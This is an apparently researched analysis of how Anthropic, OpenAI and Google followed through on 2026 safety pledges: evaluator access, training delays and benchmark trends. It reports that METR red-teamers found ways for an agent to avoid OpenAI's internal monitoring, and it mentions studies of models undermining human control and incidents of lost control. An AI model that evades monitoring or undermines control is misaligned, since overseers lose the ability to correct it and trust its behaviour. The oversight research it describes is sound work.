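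Competition continued on the day of the signing. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was presenting, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

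### How much the evaluators could see

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already ran a business group together, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

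Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, came much closer to its September promise. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

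OpenAI gave its evaluators much narrower access than Anthropic gave METR. In September, it had set out its priorities for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table compares their terms with METR's.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
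|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, over four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview freely |
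| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but objected that none of them would check whether OpenAI kept its own safety commitments. Amodei's plan had made this one of the evaluators' main jobs.

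OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. The evaluators can also ask for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a report that found no problems was limited by a lack of access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a company under investigation should not have the final say on so much of what investigators see.

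OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He accused OpenAI of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. The dismissals may have been justified, but they could make other employees afraid to speak openly to evaluators.

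Even limited access has produced useful results. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Rivals and governments would need this kind of information to agree on a speed limit.

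### What the companies delayed

Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It continued smaller research projects and said it would wait longer if its safety and security were not good enough by January. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it could better detect misuse.

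Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead by about half. But Anthropic will lose that much only if its rivals continue at full speed and Anthropic does not use the time to improve the eventual model.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one is a much smaller sacrifice. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumed there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted in September. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months.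 Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

OpenAI's clearest slowdown was its partial pause in August, before Amodei's essay. Afterwards it let its evaluators in, extended its monitoring and kept to its decision not to go public in 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the evaluators to its commitments under the White House Accord, so the accord may have had some effect. OpenAI was also under legal pressure from California, which sued it that week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

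Google seems to have changed least. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. One of its executives had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may have taken precautions it did not announce. Hassabis had supported a slowdown without promising any particular delay, so these releases did not break a promise.

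### Whether progress slowed

The companies that had promised the most kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take around four months. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

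Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend, so the index shows no sign of a slowdown. A slowdown could hardly appear there yet, because companies train a model long before they release it, and the training that Anthropic postponed had not begun by early December. A six-week delay by one company could also be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between releases. At the earlier rate of progress, it would lower the index by only about 1.6 points, less than a third of the gain from Fable 5.2.

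No one can observe how fast the companies would have gone without their promises, and a few months of scores are not enough to tell whether the promises slowed them down. Records of when each company planned to start training, when it started and how much computing power it used would be better evidence, especially if an evaluator confirmed them.

### Copying, going alone or selling shares

The episode is the quickest success of the race to the top. Altman adopted Anthropic's main commitment within hours, and less than three weeks later six companies promised some form of outside assessment. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since public alarm and the threat of new laws put pressure on all the companies at once. But Altman accepted the specific proposal in Amodei's essay, which is hard to explain without Anthropic's example. By November, OpenAI's version was much weaker than Anthropic's.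 Rivals may copy a promise quickly because it attracts praise immediately, while most of the burden of keeping it comes later.

The evidence suggests that companies will sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI stopped some training in August, and Anthropic postponed its next training run although Google was still releasing models. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by keeping the powerful model Mythos from general release between February and June. These were real delays if the companies described them accurately, but all three lasted weeks or a few months, and each company chose when its own delay would end. Longer delays might make a large difference to alignment research, but for those Amodei still wants a law that binds his rivals too.

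Some critics see the whole campaign as marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a business risk in its October prospectus. Amodei then announced it as a safety measure eleven days after the shares began trading. Anthropic still released the models that would bring in money that quarter. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

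This reading is partly convincing, but it does not explain everything. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. OpenAI also postponed its own share sale, which is an odd way to please investors. Amodei had supported regulation long before Anthropic had shares to sell, and Alberto, who found important flaws in the plan, considered him mostly honest. Amodei could sincerely want a slowdown and also know that his company would benefit from asking for one. His motives matter mainly because a company that slows down for publicity will probably speed up again once the delay becomes expensive.

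Anthropic may face that choice in January, when it decides whether its next model is ready for training. If Google or OpenAI is clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still waits, that will be a much larger sacrifice than any it has made since September. METR's staff inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic lets them publish what they see.
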